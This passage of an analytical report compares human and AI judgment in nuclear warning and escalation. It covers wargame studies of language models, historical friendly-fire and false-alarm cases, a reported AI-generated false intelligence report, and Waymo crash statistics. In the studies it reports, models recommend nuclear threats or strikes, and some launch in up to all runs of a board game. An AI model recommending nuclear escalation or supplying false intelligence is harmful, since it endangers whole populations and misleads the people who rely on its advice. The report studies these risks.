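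Jensen and colleagues used written scenarios instead of an interactive game, which let them collect far more data. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The country receiving advice varied, and some versions added sentences that raised the pressure, for a total of 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

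In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Most of these were threats, which made up 22 percent of all GLM's answers. Gemini recommended using nuclear force more often than any other model, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but it also advised against any escalation most often, in 58 percent. Its place in a ranking from cautious to aggressive therefore depends on which of these measures is used.

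Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues point out that such variation could be sound strategy, since states differ in their other means of defense, and that they could not determine from their test whether it was.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67 percent. If a model gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time on every prompt, all five answers would agree about as often, but at least four would agree on about 84 percent of prompts. The much lower observed figure suggests that the models were consistent on some prompts and inconsistent on many others. Testing a model once per scenario would not reveal this. Nearly all of the human experiments test each person only once, so nobody knows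 how often an officer would give the same answer to the same warning twice.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) put the same questions to nine models in four languages. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2. Each advised a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win, and a launch guaranteed victory. Each model answered thirty times in each language, for three situations in which its country was losing, level or already winning.

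When its country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate fell from 53 percent in English to 13 percent in Japanese. Other languages had mixed effects. French also reduced Sonnet's rate to zero but raised Gemini's to 100 percent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language.

Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Without the instruction to write its analysis in English, the same prompt had produced launches in 40 percent of runs. That instruction should make no difference to whether a strike is justified.

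By December 2026, newer generations had superseded every Claude, GPT and Gemini model in these three studies, as well as Mistral Large 3, and newer models had overtaken the others, so the exact rates are out of date. The finding that models are sensitive to wording may also be out of date, but developers would have to show this for a new model.

### One model, several launch rates

All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs in Touchent's board game. In the scenarios by Jensen and colleagues, it recommended nuclear threats or use in 8 to 23 percent of answers. In Payne's games, its behavior depended on whether there was a deadline. The rate depends so much on the test that these results can't be combined into one figure for how dangerous GPT-5.2 is.

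The same is true of people.

| Experiment | Who decided | Nuclear choice | Share who made it | Could a launch be a mistake about an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Nuclear Biscuit* | Students and policy professionals | Retaliate against a reported attack | About two-thirds | Yes, but nothing settles whether the attack is real |
| Sagan and Valentino | American public | Bomb Iran to save 20,000 soldiers | 48% to 56% | No |
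| Student's experiment, no AI adviser | Mostly people without expertise | Strike first on weak evidence | 9% | Yes |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight models | Threaten or use nuclear force in a crisis | 8% to 23% | Not scored, as there are no correct answers |
| Touchent, English prompts | Nine models | Strike an opponent that cannot retaliate | 0% to 100% | No |

The percentages in these studies are answers to different questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether AI models or people are more reckless. Models look reckless if Touchent's 100 percent is compared with the 9 percent of unaided people, but people do if the 8 percent from Jensen and colleagues is compared with the two-thirds in *The Nuclear Biscuit*.

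Even a model that never escalated in any of these games might be a poor judge of warnings. Escalation tests measure how an adviser thinks a state should respond to an opponent whose actions are known, but a warning officer has to decide whether the opponent has done anything at all. How peaceful or aggressive an adviser is may therefore be a poor guide to whether it would spot a faulty circuit or mistake sunlight on a cloud for a missile.

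### Experts and models in the same wargame

In the best-known direct comparison, from 2024, Lamparth and co-authors put national-security experts and language models through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. Because the scenario was the same, a difference in their choices could not come from the questions. This is an advantage over everything in the table except the student's experiment.

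In later summaries of the result, Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Touchent quotes the original's more careful wording, that model responses "can be more aggressive" and that changes in the scenario affected them significantly. Payne adds that the models failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents. That is a serious weakness in an adviser, because judging a warning well depends partly on who might be attacking.

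But the wargame tested how to act in a crisis and, as Jensen and colleagues note, had no nuclear options. It therefore provides no rate of wrong launches or missed attacks for either the experts or the models. The models are also out of date. As of late 2026, this evidence doesn't justify saying that "AI is more aggressive than experts" or assuming that newer models have fixed the problem.

The three 2026 studies use much better models and much more data, but none put people through the same scenarios. Jensen and colleagues chose a multiple-choice format partly because it resembles survey experiments with human respondents, so researchers could give their scenarios to officers fairly cheaply. Doing so would show whether officers and models recommend different actions, but not which of them was right.

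The student's experiment comes closest to a matched test of how people and models judge a warning. Both saw the same indicators, with and without an AI adviser, and the indicators gave a reason to call one answer wrong. The experiment is limited because the models were old, the groups were small, and most participants had never done anything like the job.

### A study that would close the gap

A better study would present one set of warnings, some true and some false, to trained officers with their usual tools, to an AI alone, and to officers working with that AI. The warnings should include the kinds that caused past false alarms, such as a test tape, a failing circuit, a real launch heading elsewhere, and reflected sunlight. They should also include false attacks that satellites and radars both appear to confirm, which officers never faced in the American alarms. All three groups should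 be able to question the sensor sites. The testers would have to write new cases that neither officers nor models could recognize.

Each answer should be a confidence rating and not just "attack" or "no attack", because two judges can differ in caution without differing in skill. Let H be the share of true warnings that a judge endorses, and F the share of false ones. A standard measure of skill is

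d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into its position on a normal distribution. Suppose that officers endorse 90 percent of true warnings and 5 percent of false ones, which gives d′ = 1.28 + 1.64 ≈ 2.9. An AI that endorses 80 percent of true warnings and 2 percent of false ones has d′ = 0.84 + 2.05 ≈ 2.9. The AI makes fewer than half as many false endorsements but misses twice as many attacks, because it is about as good at telling the two apart and simply demands more evidence. With confidence ratings, the testers could adjust the AI's threshold until both missed the same share of attacks, then compare their false endorsements.

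The mix of true and false warnings creates another difficulty. The test needs many true ones to measure missed attacks, but on duty they are extremely rare. Let π be the probability that a warning is true. If endorsing it would lead to a launch, a judge who wants to minimize expected harm should endorse it only when the evidence is at least

((1 − π) / π) × (L / D)

times as likely to appear in a real attack as in a false alarm, where L and D are the harms of a wrong launch and of a missed attack, as before. If the two harms are equal and half of the warnings are true, any evidence that favors an attack is enough. If one warning in a thousand is true, the evidence must be 999 times as likely. Officers who notice that every second warning in the test is real will sensibly become quicker to believe the next one, and their false endorsements will overstate what they would do on duty. The testers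 could tell everyone, including the AI, what probability to assume, but officers may find it hard to ignore what they have just seen.

The study would need about 85 officers per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between false endorsement rates of 5 and 2 percent. This assumes that each officer judges 20 false warnings and that the correlation between judgments by the same officer is 0.1. Each group would need about 585 judgments if they were all independent, but the correlation raises that number by a factor of 2.9, to about 1,700. A study of whole crews would need several times as many people. Even a study that large could measure only error rates of a few percent on hard cases, and researchers would have to combine those rates with logs of how often hard cases arise.

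The AI should judge every warning several times, because its answers vary and it costs little to run again. The repetitions show how consistent it is, but they don't increase the number of AIs tested. Officers could judge a few of the same warnings again some weeks later, with the repeats disguised, which would give a human figure to compare with the 43 percent agreement among the models.

Measuring automation bias is harder, because the AI has to be wrong while officers still trust it. Planting many errors would teach officers to distrust it, as a single failure did in the student's experiment. The safest design plants one error late in the test, after a long run of good advice. Some officers would see the AI endorse a false warning, and others would see it dismiss a true one. A further group should receive the same bad advice from what they believe is a fellow officer, to show how much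 of the effect is specific to machines. Because each officer would supply only one useful answer, the test would need about 45 officers per group to detect an effect as large as the student's, and about 160 per group to detect one half that size.

Officers will inevitably know they are being tested. Warning crews already train with simulated attacks, so the test cases would stand out less if they were added to routine exercises. The exercises should run on a computer with no connection to the live displays, as NORAD's officers had requested before November 1979.

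## Automated systems already in use

Outside the laboratory, people and automated systems already share decisions in combat and on the roads. The military cases are a few disasters and close calls, which investigators can study in detail but cannot turn into an error rate. Researchers can calculate a crash rate for some driverless cars, because at least one company publishes its cars' mileage as well as their crashes.

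### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in and around the Strait of Hormuz. About seven minutes before the crew fired, the airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used.

The cruiser's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles against them, measured the flight correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found from the recorded data that the airliner had climbed steadily inside its air corridor and broadcast a civilian identification code. But crew members told their captain, William Rogers, that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward the ship. The mistake probably began when an operator picked up a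 military code from an aircraft still at the airfield and attributed it to the airliner. Fogarty concluded that stress and expectation may then have led the crew to unconsciously distort what they read. He thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

In June 1980, officers rightly disbelieved a display that was wrong. On the Vincennes, the ship's system correctly measured that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. An AI reading the radar data directly would probably have reported the climb.

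The design of the displays also contributed. The large screens showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude. To see whether it was climbing, someone had to compare successive numbers on a small display during a gun battle. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended changing the displays when he endorsed Fogarty's report. If a test gave an AI the altitude history but gave the crew only the old screens, the results would count a fixable design fault as human error.

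David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, judged the same aircraft to be no threat. This shows that the evidence allowed a better answer, but his ship was not in the gun battle, so his judgment is an imperfect guide to what another captain would have done in Rogers's place.

### The Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two allied aircraft. On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its two crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's operators fired because they believed they were defending themselves.

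A British board of inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria for such missiles covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had, so more aircraft could match them by accident. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery lacked the codes for one of the identification signals and was operating without its full communications equipment, so its crew had little access to the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

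Ten days later, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system reported a ballistic missile. According to later published accounts, a commander ordered the launchers made ready while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired without a separate order to shoot. If these accounts are right, people formally kept control but did not realize that readying the launchers would let the system fire.

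The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It criticized the identification equipment, the poor exchange of information between units, and largely automatic operation that trained crews to trust the software. It also counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misclassification could kill someone.

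The two wrong shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, or 2 of 11 engagements if we count only those two and the nine missiles. The Patriot looks much more reliable by the first measure, although both describe the same events. Neither separates the crew's errors from the computer's. A crew that always followed the computer would have the same error rate as the computer, and in both cases training and procedures encouraged crews to follow it.

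### The Chinese ship, 2026

The newest case rests on anonymous sources. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, and the military began planning to intercept the ship.

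According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and the other two said that military aircraft were already in the air. The operation stopped when officials found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to questions. No public inquiry comparable to Fogarty's exists, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

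The chatbot supplied a wrong identification, an analyst used it, and other people planned an operation around it. It is unclear which of them had the chance to check it. The Jerusalem Post's summary mentions an analyst at a special operations command but doesn't make clear whether this person had used the chatbot, discovered the mistake, or both. Keating writes that CNN's report doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used the AI or how the error was discovered, but he still calls the case an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias. The case fits the description, but as in the student's experiment, there is no comparison with how people would have treated the same advice from a person.

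Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that even before AI there were bad intelligence officers who failed to question their sources or to brief others on the uncertainty. She said AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the data came from. This suggests that the right comparison is how often analysts produce false reports of this kind with and without a chatbot, but nobody has published either number.

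Someone caught the error before the boarding, so the case could also count as a success for human review. But we can't tell from one catch how many false reports got through. The phrase "almost started a war" is one unnamed person's judgment about what China would have done.

### Crashes per mile

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes its crash and mileage data on its safety website. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On the same website, Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

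| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The human benchmark starts with police crash reports and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers keep only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo's cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed article, used this method when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles.

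Matching by place matters because the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's San Francisco rate is 90 percent below the local benchmark, but the same rate would be only 66 percent below the Phoenix benchmark. The researchers cannot also match by time of day, because the human mileage data don't record it, and crashes are generally more frequent late at night.

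Crash rates for human drivers and automated systems also have to count the same unit. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make it look almost twice as bad as it should.

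American drivers don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, by a federal estimate, whereas Waymo has to report every alleged injury. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to include the missing crashes, in effect dividing the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 percent. The correction uses a national estimate, but reporting habits may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those rates are probably too low.

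In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, removed the minor incidents from the companies' reports instead of adjusting the police figures. Until June 2025, a federal order required companies to report almost any contact, however slight. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159.

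For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Changing only the reporting rule, to count all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes in the sample, would have put its rate about 80 percent above the human one.

Judging what a reasonable person would do is subjective, so Teoh and colleagues compared their answers with signs that police were involved. They found these signs in 68 percent of the "yes" cases, 42 percent of the "maybe" cases and 16 percent of the "no" cases. By these percentages, police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 that the researchers counted. Some officers may have come only because the car was a robotaxi. The filter seems reasonable, but this check doesn't clearly support the researchers' view that the filter counted too many of the companies' crashes.

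### How far independent studies agree

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that knowing the mileage is not enough for a valid comparison, because the result depends heavily on how researchers build the benchmark. In San Francisco, for example, Teoh and colleagues put the human injury-crash rate at about 1.3 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining factor of about 3.6 probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive.

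One study found that Waymo had 76 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, though this was based on only five Waymo crashes. Waymo's own figure is 90 percent. The reduction in San Francisco was just 35 percent for all crashes that someone would report to the police. People who quote these percentages without naming the outcome and the area could seem to disagree about whether the cars are much safer.

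Empty cars complicate the injury figures further. Nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so fewer people were there to be hurt. That reduces harm, but it isn't evidence of better driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the size of this effect across several companies. Someone was injured in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human-driven ones. The share was 44 percent for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human-driven crashes. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its airbag crashes are down by as much as its injury crashes. That is a good reason to think that most of its advantage is real.

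Jang also found a problem with using AI to read the crash reports, which the companies write themselves. Contact data showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but a language model using the companies' descriptions identified only 7 of the 26. Even when the model was instructed to consider only the geometry of the contact, its classifications tended to follow the company's framing. Someone using AI to classify old warning incidents from official memoranda could run into the same problem.

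The sharpest public disagreement is about deaths. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answers that we don't know. Philip Koopman, a longtime researcher on driverless-car safety, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that nobody has enough data on fatalities. Waymo also considers its mileage too low to compare deaths separately. At the rate Teoh and colleagues measured, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, so one or two more or fewer would change the result a great deal.

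The evidence on serious injuries is stronger. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. If that benchmark is right, the reduction is at least 85 percent, even allowing for the uncertainty in such a small count. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* relies partly on this outcome, but acknowledges that analyses by outside researchers would be more credible than Waymo's own. Zipper's doubt is therefore reasonable about deaths but goes too far on serious injuries, at least on the streets where Waymo has driven.

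The findings also don't extend to other driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because its competitors do not publish comparable mileage. One competitor, Cruise, stopped driverless operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Data only from companies that stay in business and choose to publish their mileage may make driverless cars as a whole look safer than they are.

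### Average, attentive or careful

All these rates describe human driving, including by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. They are the right baseline for estimating what happens if robotaxis replace average traffic. But a robotaxi often replaces a taxi or an Uber, and Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* argues that Waymo should be compared with professional drivers.

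An early comparison of robotaxis with professional drivers was retracted. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, reported the finding that Waymo's rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. The researchers later withdrew the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. It included only three Waymo crashes. In one of them, according to Miller (2026) in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, a Tesla going 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars stopped at a red light, including an empty Waymo. Even with perfect data, three crashes would have been compatible with a rate anywhere from about a third of the human rate to more than four times as high. Professional drivers may well be a better baseline for robotaxis, but nobody has yet measured that baseline well enough.

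Waymo also compares its software with an imaginary driver who is sober, rested and always looking at the danger, which it calls NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data* (Kusano, 2023) acknowledges that no real person can drive this way all the time. The Robot Report describes a test in which Waymo simulated crashes with both the reference driver and its software. The reference driver avoided 62 percent of the crashes and the software avoided 75 percent, so the software had about a third fewer collisions. This is a much smaller advantage than its 82 percent reduction in injury crashes relative to average drivers. The comparison is rough because the two reductions cover different sets of crashes and different versions of the software.

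The attentive driver model is also limited because, in the simulation, it takes over at the moment of danger, with the speed and position the driverless car already had. The simulation can show whether a person would have braked sooner, but not whether a person would already have been driving more slowly.

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from between stopped vehicles near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo calculated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*.

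A stricter baseline is the "careful and competent" driver, which Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses to set the level of safety that self-driving cars should reach. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) reports Koopman's argument for applying such a standard to the Santa Monica crash. A careful driver who saw double-parked cars, children and a crossing guard would have slowed down before any child ran out.

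Waymo's own figures give a rough idea of how much this would have helped. With constant braking, the squared speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. For the Waymo, that amount was at least

17² − 6² = 253,

enough to stop a car that had started at √253, or about 16 miles per hour. For the attentive human it was 17² − 14² = 93, enough to stop a car that had started at about 10. A human with ordinary reflexes who had slowed to 10 miles per hour would thus probably have avoided the collision that the software, at 17, did not. The calculation assumes that the child would have appeared at the same distance from the car, which is uncertain.

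The speed limit doesn't establish what a careful driver would have done. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) reports that the limit rose from 15 to 25 miles per hour about 40 feet before the crash site. At 17 miles per hour, a car covers that distance in less than two seconds. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, has not yet published a probable cause.

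| Reference driver | Result across many crashes | Result in Santa Monica |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver in the same places | Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes | Waymo probably braked faster |
| Professional driver | No reliable figure | No estimate |
| Always-attentive driver | Waymo has about a third fewer collisions in simulation | Waymo hit the child at under 6 mph instead of 14 |
| Careful and competent driver | No figure | The human might well have avoided the crash |

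Changing Lanes finds the careful standard appealing but hard to apply. Professional drivers do not all agree on how slowly to pass a school, and after a crash, anyone can say that the car should have gone more slowly. Requiring a higher standard could also delay cars that are already safer than average drivers. The newsletter proposes setting specific rules in advance for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones. This would reduce the reliance on hindsight, though less obvious situations would still have to be judged case by case.

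### What carries over to missile warning

The nearest equivalent of a mile is a warning of a given type and difficulty. Matching exposure would mean giving an AI and the officers the same mix of sunlit clouds, test launches and faulty messages, or weighting the results to account for differences in the mix, as Waymo does for streets. The disagreement over San Francisco shows how far two careful estimates can differ even when most of the data are public. Outsiders could not check the weights for warning data at all.

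Equal reporting rules would matter at least as much. An AI in a command post would probably log every answer, including brief mistakes that it corrected a second later. NORAD's older records have gaps, and officers' passing doubts rarely appear in them. Comparing every logged AI error with only the human errors that reached a memorandum would repeat the mistake of comparing minor scrapes with crashes reported to police. The testers should instead choose an outcome that both sides' records capture reliably, such as sending a false warning to the next conference.

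News coverage can't make up for missing logs. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared media-reported incidents involving driverless cars with the collisions that companies reported to California, and found the two were only weakly correlated (0.12). If press coverage reflects crashes on public streets this poorly, famous close calls are unlikely to be a better guide to how often secret warnings occur.

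As with automated driving, the standard for an AI in nuclear warning depends on whether it is compared with an average crew, a crew that is always alert or a careful crew. The alert crew has the same limitation as Waymo's attentive driver, because a comparison that begins when the warning appears leaves out everything people could have done earlier. In November 1979, officers correctly judged within minutes that an attack warning was false, but a more careful organization would not have run a test on a live warning computer. A standard that covers such precautions has to apply to the institution that runs the AI as well as to the officers.

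Driving differs from nuclear warning most in the number of ordinary trials. Waymo's cars encounter pedestrians, red lights and bad drivers every day, and the company's injury rate is based on about 180 crashes. Missile warnings that look like a real attack are far too rare to calculate a comparable rate. Even for driving, there is not enough data on the worst outcome, which matters most in nuclear warning.

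When a driverless car hits someone, investigators can measure the speed, examine the injuries and compare the crash with others. There is no comparable record of mistaken nuclear launches or undetected attacks.

After the Santa Monica collision, Waymo's other cars kept driving, investigators began collecting evidence, and engineers could change the software. The company can accept a small number of crashes while it learns, provided there are fewer than people would have caused. A government could not deploy a launch system on those terms, because the first serious error might destroy the people and institutions that would have to correct it.

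Waymo partly addressed the shortage of fatal crashes by reconstructing fatal collisions between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its own software in their place. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. A military could similarly replay the sensor data from the 1979 and 1980 false alarms through an AI. But because those alarms included no real attack, the replay could not test whether the AI would miss one.

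## How the choice of baseline changes the verdict

Suppose a developer tests an AI on 3,000 simulated false warnings, including variations on the old alarms, and it wrongly recommends a launch once. Its observed error rate is 0.033 percent. By the method used earlier for runs without errors, there is a 95 percent probability that its true error rate on such warnings is below 0.16 percent. Whether the AI is judged safer than people depends on which people it is compared with.

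| Human baseline | Human record | First impression | What the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US display conferences, 1977–1983 | No wrong launch in 18,795 | People are better | Weak evidence for people, mostly from easy cases |
| US Threat Assessment Conferences, 1977–1983 | No wrong launch in 6 | The AI is almost 190 times better | Nothing |
| Volunteers in *The Nuclear Biscuit* | About two-thirds launched | The AI is 2,000 times better | The AI launches less often than untrained people who could not check the warning |
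| Trained crews using the same AI | No data | None | Nothing yet |

The display conferences are weak evidence that people make fewer errors than the AI. If both had the same error rate, a single error would fall among the AI's 3,000 trials, rather than the people's 18,795, about 14 percent of the time. Even this evidence disappears if we leave out the routine conferences. That leaves 999 possible threats, or perhaps 1,152 with 1984 included, which is the number of false alarms that *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) gives for 1977 to 1984. With 999 human trials and equal error rates, the single error would be the AI's 75 percent of the time. The events also differ, because the AI only recommended a launch, which senior officers and a president could still have refused.

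The factor of 190 for threat assessments comes from estimated average error rates of 12.5 percent for people and 0.067 percent for the AI. But people did not wrongly launch after any of those six conferences. An AI that had judged six warnings, all correctly, would also have an estimated error rate of 12.5 percent, so the gap reflects only how many trials each side had.

The volunteers had a different task from the AI because they could do little to check the warning. To compare them fairly, the developer would have to remove the AI's sensor data and give it the same briefing and the same three options as the volunteers. The AI might then launch as often as they did, or it might never launch.

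We have to estimate the error rate of crews using the AI from a different setting. In the student's experiment, 31 percent of people followed a wrong recommendation from an adviser that had always been sensible. If crews followed the AI's wrong recommendations at the same rate, and never endorsed a warning that the AI had rejected, they would endorse about one false warning in 9,600. This is better than the AI alone, but a military deciding whether to adopt the AI needs to compare it with the same crews working without it. Using the AI would cut their errors almost tenfold if they would otherwise endorse one false warning in 1,000, but double their errors if they would otherwise endorse one in 20,000. The record of 999 possible threats is compatible with either rate.

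### Adding missed attacks

A program that never recommended a launch would beat this AI on false warnings, so we also need to know how the AI handles true ones. Take the invented officers from the proposed study, who endorse 90 percent of true warnings and 5 percent of false ones, a skill of d′ ≈ 2.93. An AI with the same skill that endorses only one false warning in 3,000 must demand very strong evidence. Its share of true warnings endorsed, H, follows from

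z(H) = 2.93 − 3.40 = −0.47,

which gives H ≈ 32 percent. It would miss 68 percent of real attacks. To match the officers' 90 percent, it would need a d′ of about 4.7.

Whether this AI is safer depends on what happens after a warning is endorsed. The table shows expected harm over 10,000 years, with the harm of one wrong launch counted as 1. The assumptions are one false warning a year, a one-in-1,000 chance of a real attack each year, and later checks that never stop a true warning.

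| Assumption | Officers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Every endorsement leads to a launch; a missed attack is as harmful as a wrong launch | 501 | 10 |
| Later checks stop 99 in 100 false endorsements; the harms are equal | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| The same checks; a missed attack does a tenth as much harm | 5.1 | 0.7 |

The AI is about fifty times safer in the first row, slightly more dangerous in the second and seven times safer in the third. Its score on false warnings is the same in all three.

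### A fault in every copy

A military might install three copies of the AI and act only if all three recommend a launch. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong once in 27 billion false warnings. But copies of one model share most of their errors, so the rate would stay close to one in 3,000.

If one false warning in 1,000 came from a fault that the simulation left out and that deceives every copy, a single copy would be wrong about once in 750 false warnings, and all three together at least once in 1,000. The AI would still look 500 times better than the volunteers, and the six threat assessments would still not settle the comparison. The display conferences would be stronger evidence against the AI, because one in 1,000 is about six times the upper limit for people. A crew that errs once in 1,000 when working alone would now be better than a single copy, although the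 AI's error rate in testing was a third of the crew's. If the testers had thought of such faults and included them at their natural frequency, 3,000 trials would have had a 95 percent chance of containing at least one.

Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, ask how errors would add up across many AI components. They identified 99 American nuclear command systems from public sources and, after interviewing experts, judged about 39 percent of them plausible candidates for deep learning. Applying that share to the highest estimate of the total, 240 systems, gives about 93. If each independently failed on one warning in 3,000, at least one would fail on about 3 percent of warnings. Many such failures would be harmless, but one component's score clearly doesn't measure the reliability of the whole system. Reiner and Wehsener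 also ask how AI would affect dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming a warning with two types of sensor. If satellite and radar data passed through models with the same flaw, the two sensors could appear to confirm a false alarm.

### Restraint that a machine might have lacked

Published arguments seldom give an error rate for either humans or AI. Most compare a famous human decision with a hypothetical AI. Michael O'Hanlon's *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* (Brookings) uses three such decisions: President Kennedy's choice of a naval quarantine over air strikes in 1962, Petrov's dismissal of the alarm in 1983, and Perroots's advice against raising the American alert level that November. O'Hanlon argues that an AI trained on the doctrine of the day might have started a nuclear war in all three cases.

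O'Hanlon assumes that doctrine pointed toward escalation and that people resisted it. This is only half true for Petrov, because his superiors had taught him that a real attack would be massive. An AI trained on the same lesson would have had the same reason to doubt a report of five missiles. O'Hanlon also writes that almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes. If the typical adviser were the human baseline, people would have failed O'Hanlon's first test.

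O'Hanlon accepts that a very good AI might have shown restraint, perhaps more than some people. His conclusion that no AI should be able to start a nuclear war doesn't depend on how AI compares with people, because a government could reasonably refuse to risk an irreversible mistake by a system it can't test on real attacks.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) states that a Soviet counterstrike would have been likely if Petrov had passed on the warning, and that an AI in control could have triggered a nuclear war. This comparison is between an officer who could only report and a machine that could launch. If Podvig's account is right, Petrov's report alone would probably not have led to a launch, and an AI that did only his job would have reported to the same superiors.

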